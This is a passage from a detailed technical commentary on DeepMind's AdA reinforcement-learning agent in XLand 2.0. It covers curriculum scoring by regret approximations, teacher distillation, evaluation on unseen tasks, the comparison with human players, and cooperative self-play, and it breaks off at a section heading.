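TD error and regret can easily differ. An agent that always fails a task and correctly expects to fail has no TD error, yet its regret may be as large as possible. In a task that depends on luck, an agent may keep having large TD errors even when it has nothing left to learn.

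Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the two scores most often used with PLR. Positive value loss averages the agent's value errors but counts only those where the outcome was better than expected. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's value estimates from the highest total reward it has earned on the task. The researchers compared both scores with learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

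Researchers took the best agent that PLR had trained to steer a simulated robot through mazes and tested it on 2,500 mazes, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that mazes the agent had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones. Averaged over training, the agent already succeeded in about 85% of its attempts at the mazes in PLR's archives, whose mean learnability was only 0.01 or 0.02. When the researchers selected mazes directly for learnability, the mean was 0.22 and the resulting agents were more robust.

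Rutherford and colleagues blame the approximations of regret, not regret itself. When they chose only from solvable mazes and scored each one by the agent's failure rate, which is close to true regret in that setting, the results matched those of their own method. They think the approximations fail in particular because value is hard to estimate when an agent sees only part of its surroundings, as AdA does.

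They also tested task selection on XLand-MiniGrid, a simplified two-dimensional environment modelled on XLand. Selecting for learnability again beat both PLR and random sampling. The tasks PLR selected began with about as many rules as randomly drawn ones and had fewer as training went on, whereas AdA's tasks became more complex.

These findings do not transfer directly to AdA, which used neither of the two scores. AdA's score is closer to the L1 value loss, a third score whose results Rutherford and colleagues plot in an appendix but do not discuss. The L1 value loss averages the size of both positive and negative errors, and blends errors over several steps. Without the blending, it is AdA's one-step TD error.

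Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that positive value loss counts only results that are better than the agent predicted, while hard tasks tend to produce worse ones. AdA's score counts both, so it avoids this flaw. But AdA's designers acknowledged that TD errors usually grow as an agent earns more reward, which could still bias the archive towards tasks AdA was already doing well on.

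Mead and colleagues also tested mazes in which the agent sometimes needs a key to open a door, a dependency much like a production rule in XLand. Few random mazes require the key. PLR did extremely poorly with either of the usual scores, and selecting for learnability did poorly too. PLR did much better with a new score based on how far the agent falls short of the best result possible according to its own value estimates, so selecting for learnability is not always better than PLR.

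According to *PACE* (2026), errors in the value estimates can distort the usual scores, and a better measure is how much training on a task changes the policy's weights. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo can favour tasks on which an agent does badly only because of randomness.

Even true regret can mislead when chance or missing information makes some of it unavoidable. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes this problem as regret stagnation. XLand 2.0 would be prone to it if PLR used first-trial scores, since no agent can know a hidden rule in advance. Using last-trial scores reduces the problem because AdA has had a chance to discover the rule by then.

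PLR clearly raised AdA's scores. There is much less evidence that it selected the tasks with the highest regret, and the argument that regret-based training guards against proxy goals depends on that selection. An agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal and accurately predicts the resulting low reward produces little TD error, even though its regret may be high.

### A small teacher for a large agent

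A large network learns slowly from reward alone when it starts with random weights. DeepMind therefore trained a smaller teacher agent first and used it to guide AdA's first four billion steps, a technique called distillation. The teacher had 23 million Transformer parameters, about a seventh as many as the single-player AdA. It learned from scratch over 25 billion steps, using the same method as AdA but without distillation.

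During distillation, AdA chose its own actions. At each step, the teacher received the same history and calculated how likely it would have been to choose each action. An extra loss then pulled AdA's policy towards the teacher's:

Σᵢ KL(π̃ₜ₊ᵢ ‖ π̂ᵢ)

This loss has the same form as Muesli's policy loss, except that the target π̃ₜ₊ᵢ is the teacher's policy at step *t* + *i*. The designers gave it a weight of 4, compared with 1 for the reward and value losses, and added a small penalty on large network weights. Because AdA chose its own actions, the teacher's guidance covered the situations AdA got into, including those that resulted from its mistakes.

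The loss is lower when AdA agrees with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right, so AdA could pick up any bias the teacher has. The single-player AdA then trained for another 96 billion steps without the teacher, which could correct any such bias that lowered its reward.

Training the single-player version took about five weeks on 64 Google TPUv3 devices, with one week for the teacher and four for AdA. At 7.5 steps a second, AdA's 100 billion steps amount to more than 400 years of play. Its performance had not levelled off when training ended.

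### What distillation added

DeepMind tested distillation on the mixture of one-player and two-player tasks. It trained agents with 23 million and 265 million parameters, each with and without a 23-million-parameter teacher. After 22 billion steps, the large agent did much worse than the small one when neither had a teacher, but clearly better when both did.

A teacher therefore made the larger network useful within that amount of training. The large agent might still have caught up without a teacher if it had trained for longer, since 22 billion steps is less than a third of the training that the final two-player version received. The agents with a teacher also benefited indirectly from the 22 billion steps the teacher had already taken.

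A second experiment counted the teacher's training steps as part of the student's total. The designers trained a 23-million-parameter agent for 25 billion steps, then used it to teach a new agent of the same size. At the same total number of steps, the student scored much higher than the original agent in episodes of 13 trials, and the gap was largest at the 20th percentile. Starting again with a teacher was therefore a better use of further training than continuing with the first agent.

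The designers suspect that an agent picks up poor internal representations early in training, when its behaviour is still close to random, and then has trouble unlearning them. A student that learns from a competent teacher could avoid that phase. The designers did not test this explanation directly.

DeepMind tested whether a second round of distillation would help. After the student had trained for 25 billion steps, it became the teacher of a third agent of the same size. The third agent improved on the second, but by less than the second had improved on the first.

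## Results on 1,000 unseen tasks

DeepMind tested the trained single-player AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator that had produced its training tasks. It excluded any test task whose game, the combination of goal and production rules, was already in the training pool. The terrain was also new, but some individual goals may have appeared in training, since XLand 2.0 has only a few hundred goals.

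AdA played each task in episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials. Its training episodes had at most six trials, so the 8-trial and 13-trial lengths were also new to it. Thirteen trials take between two and nine minutes, depending on the task.

AdA samples its actions from its policy and starts each trial facing a random direction, so its score on a task varies between runs. The standard deviation of the score from a single run was as high as 0.43. Averaging 50 runs for each combination of task and episode length reduced this to at most 0.06.

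### What a score means

Raw rewards aren't comparable between tasks, because some trials last four times as long as others and some goals take longer to reach. DeepMind therefore divided AdA's reward on each task by an estimate of the best reward possible. To get the estimate, the designers took a copy of AdA saved after 40 billion training steps and trained it further on the test tasks themselves, which is called fine-tuning. They dropped the curriculum, drew the tasks uniformly and continued until the copy stopped improving, which took less than half a billion steps. The score is then:

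score = AdA's reward in the last trial ÷ the fine-tuned copy's highest last-trial reward

The highest reward usually came from episodes of 13 trials. If AdA earns a reward of 12 in its last trial and the copy's highest reward is 15, AdA's score is 12/15, or 0.8.

A score of 1 means that AdA did as well on an unfamiliar task as a closely related agent that had practised it. This is a demanding standard, but AdA can meet it without playing perfectly. The related agent has the same kind of network as AdA and started from the same training, so it may miss the same solutions. If a perfect player could earn 20 on a task but both agents earn 2, AdA still scores 1.

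AdA's score on a task is nearly meaningless if the reference agent earns almost nothing on it, and undefined if the agent earns nothing. This can happen in practice. In the probe task Spacer Tool, the player has to push two objects together using a third, because lifting or touching either of them destroys it. Some human players solved this task, but neither AdA nor an agent fine-tuned on the probe tasks did.

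Scores can also exceed 1. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* attributes this to noise and possibly to AdA being better than the copy. The second explanation is plausible because AdA trained for another 60 billion steps on the general pool after the copy branched off.

Even a perfect player may score well below 1 on a first attempt. In the probe task Three Spheres Jumbled, only one of three spheres produces the goal object, and the player has time to reach just one in each 10-second trial. A perfect player picks the right sphere a third of the time on the first trial, so it averages about 0.33. A low zero-shot score may therefore reflect missing information as well as poor play.

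DeepMind summarises the 1,000 scores with the median and the 20th percentile. It reports the 20th percentile because a high value means that AdA does reasonably well on at least 80% of tasks, whereas a few outstanding results can raise an average. Suppose one agent scores 1 on 60% of tasks and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.6 on every task. Both average 0.6, but the first agent's 20th percentile is 0 and the second's is 0.6. Their medians are 1 and 0.6, respectively.

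### How much AdA improved

The version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* presented at ICML gives these results:

| Measure | One trial | Thirteen trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| 20th-percentile score | 0.04 | 0.61 |

AdA also earned some reward on 88% of the tasks at its first attempt, though a moment of success is enough to earn some. The 20th percentile is more informative. AdA scored 0.04 or less on a fifth of the tasks at its first attempt, and with thirteen trials it scored at least 0.61 on four-fifths of them. The lowest-scoring fifth may contain different tasks in each case, so these figures don't show how much AdA improved on any one task.

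More trials improved AdA's performance on over 80% of the test set. According to the preprint of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the gain was especially large from one trial to two, with smaller gains after that. One success or informative failure can completely change the next attempt, while later trials mostly save time.

Even so, 28% of the tasks had scores of 0.8 or less after thirteen trials. AdA may have been limited on the longest tasks because its memory spans at most six 40-second trials. By the thirteenth trial, it could no longer recall the first few directly, though it could still benefit from them if it had repeated what worked in more recent trials.

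AdA's zero-shot scores matched those of the agent trained only on single trials, so these gains did not make its first attempts worse.

### Three trials of Wrong Pair Disappears

A randomly generated task is often hard for a person to follow, so the designers used the probe tasks to study how AdA's behaviour changed. Their main example is the harder version of Wrong Pair Disappears, which hides both the rule that makes the goal object, a black cube, and the dead-end rule. If A, B and C stand for the three kinds of object involved, the rules are:

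1. A touching B → black cube
2. C touching B → nothing

The terrain adds to the difficulty, because it limits the player's view and has one-way drops.

In the run that DeepMind illustrates, each trial lasted 20 seconds. In the first trial, AdA combined the wrong pair of objects, reached the dead end and earned 0. In the second, it found the combination that makes the black cube and earned 13. In the third, it used the same combination but collected the objects more efficiently and earned 16. These are raw rewards, not scores relative to the fine-tuned copy. If holding the cube earns one point per second, AdA got it after about 7 seconds in the second trial and 4 seconds in the third.

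Both improvements count as adaptation, but only the first required AdA to discover how the task worked by finding the right rule. The second came from carrying out the solution faster.

AdA's mean reward on this task rose with the number of trials, and with eight trials its reward in the last one was close to the fine-tuned agent's. These averages support the example, which on its own could have been a lucky run. According to the project's website, its recordings show common patterns, not what AdA does in every episode.

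### What "hypothesis-driven exploration" means

In early trials, AdA tries different combinations of objects until it finds a solution or reaches a dead end, a behaviour its designers call "hypothesis-driven exploration". Once it has a solution, it repeats and refines it. The designers observed this pattern in many of the probe tasks.

Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) compares AdA to a scientist who forms hypotheses, runs experiments and refines theories. The article is a write-up of a talk by Edward Hughes, one of AdA's designers. DeepMind's evidence consists of scores, recorded paths and videos. These show that AdA's experience changed what it did next, but not that its network represents possible rules and chooses actions to test them.

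A simpler strategy could also produce rising scores. Three Spheres Jumbled makes the difference easy to calculate. One kind of player remembers which spheres have failed and never tries them again. Another remembers only successes: it goes back to a sphere that worked, but otherwise picks one of the three at random. If finding the right sphere always earns a score of 1, their average scores in the last trial would be as follows (these are calculations, not AdA's results):

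| Player | One trial | Two trials | Three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Remembers only successes | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Also rules out failures | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The second player improves a lot without learning from failure. To tell which strategy AdA uses, researchers would need to count how often it retries a combination that has already failed and compare that rate with chance. In the run of Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA switched to a different pair after one failed, which fits learning from failure, but a single switch could be luck.

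A player can rule out failures without planning its experiments, by trying whatever seems most likely to earn reward now and learning from the result. Planned exploration means choosing an action partly for the information it provides, even when another action seems likely to earn more immediate reward.

### One trial or eight

As noted earlier, AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether the episode had one trial or eight, and this held at every percentile of the test set. An agent that gave up early reward to explore should sometimes have scored lower in the first of eight trials, so DeepMind's most direct evidence about planning is negative.

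The result can reveal only exploration that lowers reward. If two actions have the same expected reward, AdA might choose the more informative one when it has more trials left, and its first-trial score would not change.

One of the designers' two explanations is that ignoring the number of trials is the best policy in XLand 2.0. If so, the result doesn't show whether AdA can plan its exploration, because AdA had no reason to do so in the test tasks. In most of them, a player has to make the goal object before it can earn any reward, so it gives up little by experimenting.

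If training instead discouraged AdA from giving up reward, by discounting later rewards and counting the reward from every trial, then AdA never learned to sacrifice reward for information. Its discoveries would be a by-product of trying to succeed immediately.

An invented example shows how strong the effect of discounting could be. Suppose an episode has eight trials, each lasting 20 seconds, or 150 steps. A familiar solution earns a reward of 1 per step for the last 50 steps of every trial. If the player spends the whole first trial exploring, it earns nothing in that trial but finds a faster solution, which earns 1 per step for the last 100 steps of each of the other seven.

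| Choice | Total reward | Discounted total at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Use the familiar solution | 400 | 18.6 |
| Explore first | 700 | 10.9 |

Exploring earns 75% more reward here, but AdA is trained to maximise discounted reward, which is higher for the familiar solution. An agent that had learned this objective perfectly would not explore.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, identified another way that training can discourage exploration. Early in training, an agent can't yet make good use of what it discovers, so giving up immediate reward to explore lowers its total reward. It then learns to stop exploring and never gets the experience it would need to learn that exploration can increase its reward.

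Norman and Clune demonstrated the problem on a bandit with 100 pulls. One lever always gave a reward of 0.5, while the others gave 0 on average but usually included one that was better. They trained five agents with RL², Duan and colleagues' method. Four learned to pull only the safe lever, for a total reward of 50, and the average across all five was 56.1. Norman and Clune's method, which trains one policy to explore and another to use the results, averaged 127.7. RL² did well when the safe lever gave 0 instead, so that exploring did not reduce the expected reward.

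Norman and Clune did not test AdA, but they suggest that it may have the same weakness, and that its performance may depend on tasks that don't require it to sacrifice reward. This kind of training doesn't always produce the weakness. Wang and colleagues' agent learned to pull the low-reward eleventh lever first because it revealed where the best reward was.

Agents can also explore without any incentive to plan ahead. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents based on a language model to play Frozen Lake, a small grid world with holes to avoid, and a bandit with three levers. They gave no bonus for exploring, and in one version they credited only reward from the current attempt.

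In the bandit, the agents still explored, with no appreciable loss of performance. Their choices varied at first and became more consistent as evidence accumulated. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a guess about the levers at random, favoring likelier guesses, then acts as if it were true. In Frozen Lake, however, removing credit for later attempts lowered the average score from 0.67 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a player that always wins.

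AdA's trial-and-error behaviour therefore doesn't show that it plans its experiments. A better test would be a task with a modest reward that AdA knows how to get and a larger one that it can find only by experimenting. The probe task "Crafting Tree, Hidden Shortcut" comes close. A visible chain of rules leads to the goal, and a hidden rule offers a faster route. If AdA searched for the shortcut more often with eight trials than with one, and got less reward in the first trial as a result, that would be evidence of planning. If it kept to the visible route even when searching would clearly increase its total reward, that would suggest training had discouraged it from exploring.

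## The comparison with 100 human players

DeepMind asked 100 people to play the 30 single-player probe tasks and compared their scores with AdA's. The claim of "human-timescale" adaptation is based on this comparison. AdA's scores on the 1,000 test tasks rise with practice, but without a benchmark they don't show whether it learns quickly or slowly. Each person played alone, not with or against AdA.

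### How DeepMind ran the study

DeepMind recruited the players through an internal crowdsourcing pool and paid them. Before the probe tasks, the players did 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty, which introduced the mouse and keyboard controls, the display and the mechanics of XLand.

Each player met each probe task in only one episode, of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials, because a person who has already found the right pair of objects will remember it. DeepMind can wipe AdA's memory and give it the same task again with a different number of trials. Each player's number of trials varied from task to task, so the same person might get one trial at Spacer Tool and eight at Antimatter.

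With 100 players and 30 tasks, the study had 3,000 episodes, or 20 for each combination of task and episode length. Technical faults such as lost internet connections prevented players from completing 3.4% of them. That left an average of 19.3 results per combination and never fewer than 17. (The caption to DeepMind's chart of individual tasks mentions "19 human players", which is roughly the number behind each point and not the size of the study.)

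The human results for different episode lengths therefore come from different people, so a higher score with eight trials than with one is a difference between groups and doesn't show anyone's progress. Chance also affects an average of 19 human results more than an average of 50 runs, which DeepMind used for AdA. If people's scores varied as much as AdA's, the human average could have a standard deviation of about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for AdA. An error of that size could easily mislead on a single task, but it matters less for a median over 30 tasks.

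Players also learned from one probe task to the next. DeepMind gave each player the tasks in a different order and kept similar tasks apart, so that no task had higher scores just because it always came late. This spreads the benefit of experience evenly across tasks but doesn't remove it. On average, a player had played between 14 and 15 other probe tasks before starting a given one, while AdA started every episode with an empty memory.

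### Two ways of plotting the result

The first plot shows last-trial scores relative to the scores of a copy of AdA that DeepMind fine-tuned on the probe tasks. For each number of trials per episode, DeepMind took the median over the 30 tasks, separately for AdA and the human players. Both medians rose as the number of trials increased.

The second plot rescales each group's results by that group's own range:

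rescaled score = (score − group's lowest score) ÷ (group's highest score − group's lowest score)

DeepMind rescaled the results to account for systematic differences between the groups. After rescaling, AdA's curve lies above the human one. In the ICML version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind concludes that AdA improves over at least as short a timescale as people do.

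Rescaling removes the difference in skill between the groups, but it also removes the size of the improvement. The following invented scores show the effect:

| | 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials | 5 trials | 8 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, score | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Group B, score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Group A, rescaled | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
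| Group B, rescaled | 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1 |

Group B improves six times as much as group A, but group A has the higher rescaled curve because it makes most of its small gain in the second trial. A higher curve shows only that a larger share of a group's improvement came early. In the preprint, DeepMind divided each group's scores by its highest score without subtracting the lowest. This keeps some information about how much each group improved, but it still favours a group that starts close to its own best score.

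The rescaled plot alone would therefore be weak evidence. DeepMind also plotted the raw reward for every task, which doesn't exaggerate small gains. According to the preprint of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, both groups adapted on most tasks, and AdA's reward rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few trials. These plots support the claim better, although DeepMind doesn't specify how many tasks "most" means, and a steep rise can partly reflect a poor first attempt.

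"Human timescale" refers to the rate of improvement. Given the same number of trials, AdA improves about as quickly as people who have had some practice in XLand. An agent could improve at this rate while playing much better or much worse than people throughout. The longest human episodes had eight trials and contained between 80 seconds and a little over five minutes of play.

The project's website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA as adapting to the probe tasks "as effectively and efficiently as humans", a phrase that also appears in the paper. "Efficiently" fits the rescaled plot, but "effectively" suggests equal results, which rescaling can't establish. The Decoder's *Deepmind AdA brings foundation models to reinforcement learning* calls the few minutes AdA needs "human-level", which readers could easily take to mean skill.

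The study also compares how well AdA and the human players scored, not how they explored the tasks. DeepMind described AdA's paths through several tasks in detail, but for people it published only scores and a few example recordings. Even if AdA and the players improved at the same rate, they could have explored in quite different ways.

### Unequal conditions

People and AdA played the same tasks under different conditions:

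| | People | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 480,000 pixels (800 × 600) | 6,912 pixels (72 × 96) |
| Goal and visible rules | On screen, with unlimited reading time before each trial | As numbers at every step |
| Connection | Over a network, with occasional lag | No lag reported |
| Practice in XLand | 23 tasks | 100 billion steps |
| Experience outside XLand | Years of everyday life | None |
| Memory of earlier probe tasks | Kept | Wiped |

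Lag may have lowered the human scores, as DeepMind acknowledges in the preprint. XLand can run on a player's own computer, but because the players came from a crowdsourcing pool, they had to connect to DeepMind's servers. DeepMind placed the servers close to the players, but some still reported delays.

Rescaling corrects for lag if lag lowers every score by the same fraction. But a delay could stop someone from carrying out a solution they had already found. Their score would then stay at zero in later trials, as if they had learned nothing. Lag could therefore make people look slower to adapt as well as less skilled.

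Human players had the advantage of a sharper image, with about 69 times as many pixels as AdA's, which made small or distant objects easier to identify. Before every trial, they could also study the goal and any visible rules for as long as they liked without using up trial time. In a task with no hidden rules, they could plan the whole solution before the trial began. AdA has no such pause, so an equal number of trials doesn't mean equal time to think.

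Prior experience is harder to compare because the human players and AdA had such different kinds. If the five episode lengths were equally common, each person played about 114 trials of the probe tasks, or between 19 and 76 minutes. Even including the practice tasks, that is negligible compared with AdA's more than 400 years in XLand. AdA had already learned the controls, the physics and the usual structure of a task before the comparison began.

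People, however, arrived with decades of experience with real objects, and most had presumably used a mouse and keyboard before. The designers also based the probe tasks on situations that people find intuitive. They remark that Crafting Pyramid, with its chain of seven rules, seems easy for humans. A person can recognise the pattern after a step or two and continue it. The same task is hard for an agent trained by reward because it gets no reward along the way.

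The comparison can't show whether people or AdA learn more efficiently overall, because it covers only the last few minutes of learning, after very different preparation. People needed far less practice in XLand to reach that point, but they already knew what an object is and that it still exists when out of sight.

### Tuning on the probe tasks

AdA never trained on the probe tasks. DeepMind checked them against the training pool, as it did the test tasks. However, DeepMind used scores on the probe tasks to choose the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) for the agent it compared with people.

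To rank different versions of the agent, DeepMind calculated each one's median last-trial score on the probe tasks at every episode length from 1 to 13 trials. One version ranked above another only if it did at least as well at every length and better at one or more. DeepMind then used a method from game theory to turn these comparisons into a single number for each version. The first human plot also uses the median last-trial score, so DeepMind chose AdA's settings partly by the same measure it then used to compare AdA with people.

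This kind of selection favours lucky results. If five versions are equally good but chance scatters their measured scores with a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest-scoring version will look about 0.05 better than it is, on average. The effect on AdA is unknown but probably modest, because a handful of settings can't contain the solution to a particular task as trained weights can.

Tuning is unlikely to explain why AdA improves over trials at all, because AdA also improved on more than 80% of the 1,000 test tasks. But the human players didn't attempt those tasks, so they can be compared with AdA only on 30 tasks that the designers wrote and had already used to improve the agent. Several of the 30 are variants of each other, so they provide less independent evidence than 30 unrelated tasks would.

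### Where people and AdA differ

The median over 30 tasks is the average of the 15th and 16th scores when ranked. A group could fail its 14 worst tasks completely without lowering the median, so two groups can have similar medians even if their scores on individual tasks differ widely. DeepMind gives one example of a task where AdA did better and one where the human players did.

People can solve Spacer Tool, the task in which the player must push two objects together with a third, but AdA can't. In the preprint, DeepMind attributes this to such situations being "extremely rare in XLand".

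Players in XLand usually bring objects together by picking one up and carrying it. In another probe task, Push, Don't Lift, hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts, so the player has to push the objects with its body. In Spacer Tool, the player's touch also destroys the objects, so the player has to move them with another object. Adults have used one object to move another many times, but AdA had almost no reason to learn to do so.

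More trials would probably not have helped AdA, because the fine-tuned copy failed too. The copy probably failed because the reward comes only once the objects are in place. An agent that never pushes one object with another earns no reward, so training has no success to reinforce. AdA did not solve the task even after a human demonstration.

By contrast, AdA can solve Small Workstation, All Rules Visible, but people can't. Eight objects lie near the player's starting position on top of a tall plateau. The player has to combine them in ways that trigger five different rules, some more than once. If the player hits an object too hard, it can fly off the edge.

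The player can read all the rules of this version of the task in advance, though another version has hidden rules. People also had unlimited time to work out the right order, so the remaining difficulty is moving objects quickly and precisely in a small space. DeepMind suggests that this is why the human players failed.

Lag would also do the most damage in this kind of task, and AdA's long practice with the controls would help the most. AdA's success here is therefore better evidence of skill in handling objects than of fast adaptation. Repeating the task with people playing on their own computers would show how much of the gap was due to the connection.

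The scores on most of the other tasks appear only as curves in a chart. The curves show broad patterns, such as which group improves, but not exactly how far apart people and AdA were.

### Four tasks that look the same

Differences in prior knowledge matter least in the four Same Signature tasks, the look-alike tasks introduced earlier, which differ only in their hidden rules:

| Task | What the hidden rules require |
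|---|---|
| Match Colours | Bring two objects of the same colour close together, using one of the three rules |
| Three Steps | Trigger all three rules |
| Two Dead Ends | Trigger the one useful rule and avoid the other two |
| Destroy to Protect | Get near a black sphere to destroy it, then make the yellow cube |

In all four tasks, the same actions lead to the same observations at least until the player does something that triggers a rule in one task but not in another, or triggers rules with different effects.

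No single plan suits all four tasks. Triggering every available rule is necessary in Three Steps but makes the goal unreachable in Two Dead Ends. If a player in Two Dead Ends is equally likely to trigger any of the three rules first, and either dead end ruins the trial, the player has a two-in-three chance of failing the first trial, regardless of skill. A player that remembers and avoids the dead ends it has already triggered will succeed by the third trial at the latest.

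Even failures in Destroy to Protect are hard to learn from. A player that leaves the black sphere in place may be looking only at the yellow cube, which disappears for no obvious reason. To do better next time, the player has to connect the loss with an object elsewhere that it never touched.

Neither group can tell from general knowledge which rules apply, so both have to find out by acting. Improvement from the first trial to the last is therefore clearer evidence of learning during the episode than it would be in a task like Spacer Tool, where people start with the right idea.

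Experience from earlier tasks may have affected the human results. Each person played all four tasks and, on average, had already played one or two of the others when starting any given one. Someone who recognised the world would already know where the objects were, which would help, but they might also expect the old rules to apply and waste a trial on a combination that had worked before. DeepMind varied the task order, which averages over these effects but doesn't separate them. AdA kept no memory of earlier Same Signature tasks, so they could neither help nor mislead it.

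## Playing with partners

A player with a partner has to learn how the partner behaves as well as how the world works. The larger version of AdA, which trained on one-player and two-player tasks, did well when paired with a copy of itself. DeepMind never paired it with a person, so the closest evidence on human partners comes from other agents.

### How the two-player agent trained

All the two-player tasks are fully cooperative, so both players have the same goal and earn reward whenever it is satisfied. However, the task generator chooses separately for each player which parts of the production rules to hide, so one player may be able to read a rule that the other can't.

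Goals and rules can also refer to a particular player. In the probe task Irreversible Production for Two, both players score when the first player holds a yellow sphere. The second player earns nothing by picking up a yellow sphere, but it can help make one.

This version of XLand 2.0 could also freeze objects in place, so players had to bring other objects to them. In half of the tasks, each kind of starting object had a 20% chance of being frozen, provided the task stayed solvable. The single-player AdA trained without frozen objects.

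AdA trained with partners drawn from a pool that came to include past copies of itself, a method called fictitious self-play. At first the pool contained only a player that acts at random. The program added a copy of the current AdA every 500 million steps, which makes about 140 copies over the run of 70 billion steps. Every member of the pool was equally likely to be drawn, so the random player's share fell from 100% to less than 1%, and averaged about 4%. AdA's actual mix of partners may have differed, because prioritised level replay then selected among combinations of world, game and partner.

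The pool gave AdA practice with partners at many skill levels. But apart from the random player, the partners all came from the same training run, so they may have shared habits.

### Results with a copy of itself

DeepMind tested this version on 1,000 unseen two-player tasks in self-play, meaning that AdA controlled both players. The two copies have the same weights but separate memories, so one can learn from the other's experience only by observing what happens in the world.

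AdA adapted on almost 90% of these tasks, compared with just over 80% for the single-player version on its own test set. The two figures come from different agents and different tasks, so they don't show that having a partner makes adaptation easier.

To find out how much the second player contributed, DeepMind compared self-play with games in which AdA's partner acted at random. The comparison used only the 216 test tasks that one player could solve alone and whose goals and rules did not mention players. AdA played each task with the random partner once in each role, and DeepMind kept the higher score in case one role had an advantage. Keeping the higher score slightly favours the games with the random partner.

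Self-play still did much better, on the first attempt and after several trials. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* concludes that the two copies were dividing the work.

### Division of labour or just a second player

The gap has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the random partner hurt AdA's score, since it could knock an object off a ledge or push two objects together and trigger a dead end. DeepMind's chart presents these games as single-agent performance, but AdA might have scored higher with no partner.

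The other explanation is that two competent players can score higher than one without cooperating, because the pair has two chances to finish early. Suppose a trial lasts 30 seconds, and a player working alone is equally likely to reach the goal at any moment in it. On average, it finishes after 15 seconds and earns reward for the remaining 15. If a second player of the same ability joins, ignores the first and never gets in its way, the faster of the two finishes after 10 seconds on average. Both then earn reward for 20 seconds, a third more than the player working alone.

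Two further comparisons would help separate these explanations. Pairing AdA with a partner that never moves would remove the harm done by random actions. Running AdA alone twice on each task and keeping the better result from each pair of trials would estimate what two independent players could achieve. If self-play beat that estimate, the copies would have to be helping each other, by sharing the work or learning from each other's discoveries.

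DeepMind's recordings give more direct evidence of cooperation. With only a few trials, the copies explored, sometimes separately and sometimes together. With more trials, they settled on a solution and split the work to shorten their routes. DeepMind notes that training did not explicitly reward this behaviour except through the shared goal. That is still a considerable incentive, because both players earn more when they finish sooner.

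On the 216 tasks, a second copy of AdA is a much more useful partner than a random player, but these results don't show how much of the benefit comes from dividing the work. Solving a task that neither player can solve alone is better evidence of cooperation.

### Passing objects over a wall

In the probe task Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, an opaque wall separates the players, so each can see only its own half of the world. The world starts with three objects, two of them frozen, and the players have to pass three objects over the wall in a particular order.

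Since only one of the starting objects can move, production rules must create the others that cross. The following invented sequence shows how such a task can work:

1. The first player passes the movable object over the wall.
2. The second player brings it to a frozen object on its side. The two turn into a new object, which the second player passes back.
3. The first player brings the new object to the other frozen object. This makes the goal object, which the first player passes over the wall for its partner to hold.

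Neither player can skip a step or do the other's part. A player that passes an object has to wait for something to come back and can't see what its partner is doing. If the partner drops the object out of reach or hasn't worked out the rule, the first player sees only that nothing arrives.

AdA's average reward on this task rose with the number of trials. In DeepMind's example from an eight-trial episode, the copies pass the objects and earn reward in the last trial.

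This is clear evidence of coordination, but the players don't have to agree on who works on which side, because the wall determines their roles. They still have to discover what to do with each object and when to pass it.

In another probe task, Coordinated Exchange, both players can reach the whole world, but each has to create an object and then hold the one its partner made. To succeed, the players would therefore have to choose complementary roles themselves. DeepMind designed 28 two-player probe tasks, and its preprint charts AdA's performance on two of them, Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly and Irreversible Production for Two. AdA improved on both with more trials.

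### Why a copy is an easy partner

DeepMind tested AdA with copies of itself and with a random player as partners. The 100 people in the comparison group each played alone, and no reported experiment paired AdA with a human.

An agent that plays well with a copy of itself may not play well with a person, because many cooperative tasks have several good solutions that work only if both players choose the same one. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Game theorists call each solution an equilibrium because neither person gains by changing sides alone.

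In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built a small grid game to study this problem. A red player and a blue player start on opposite sides and earn reward for reaching different green squares, one above them and one below. Red can go up while blue goes down, or the other way round. Agents trained in self-play can learn either convention and do well with the partner they trained with.

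If separate training runs settle on each convention equally often, the red player from one run and the blue player from another will head for the same square half the time. Jha and colleagues found that self-play agents coordinated poorly with partners from other runs, even on the layout they had trained on.

Self-play works better in competitive games than in cooperative ones. A competitor that settles into a habit gives its opponent something to exploit, so both players keep meeting new strategies. Partners in a cooperative game have no reason to leave a convention that works.

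AdA's training may reduce this problem. The worlds and rules vary so much that a convention like "red goes up" would be useless in most tasks, and the past copies it trained with may not all have behaved alike. AdA can also remember a clash in one trial and try something else in the next.

A person may respond to a clash in ways that AdA's copies never did. If both players change their plans, they clash again. People may also wait for a partner to take the lead or expect it to understand a gesture. AdA never trained with humans, so it had no chance to learn these habits.

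### An agent that follows a recorded human

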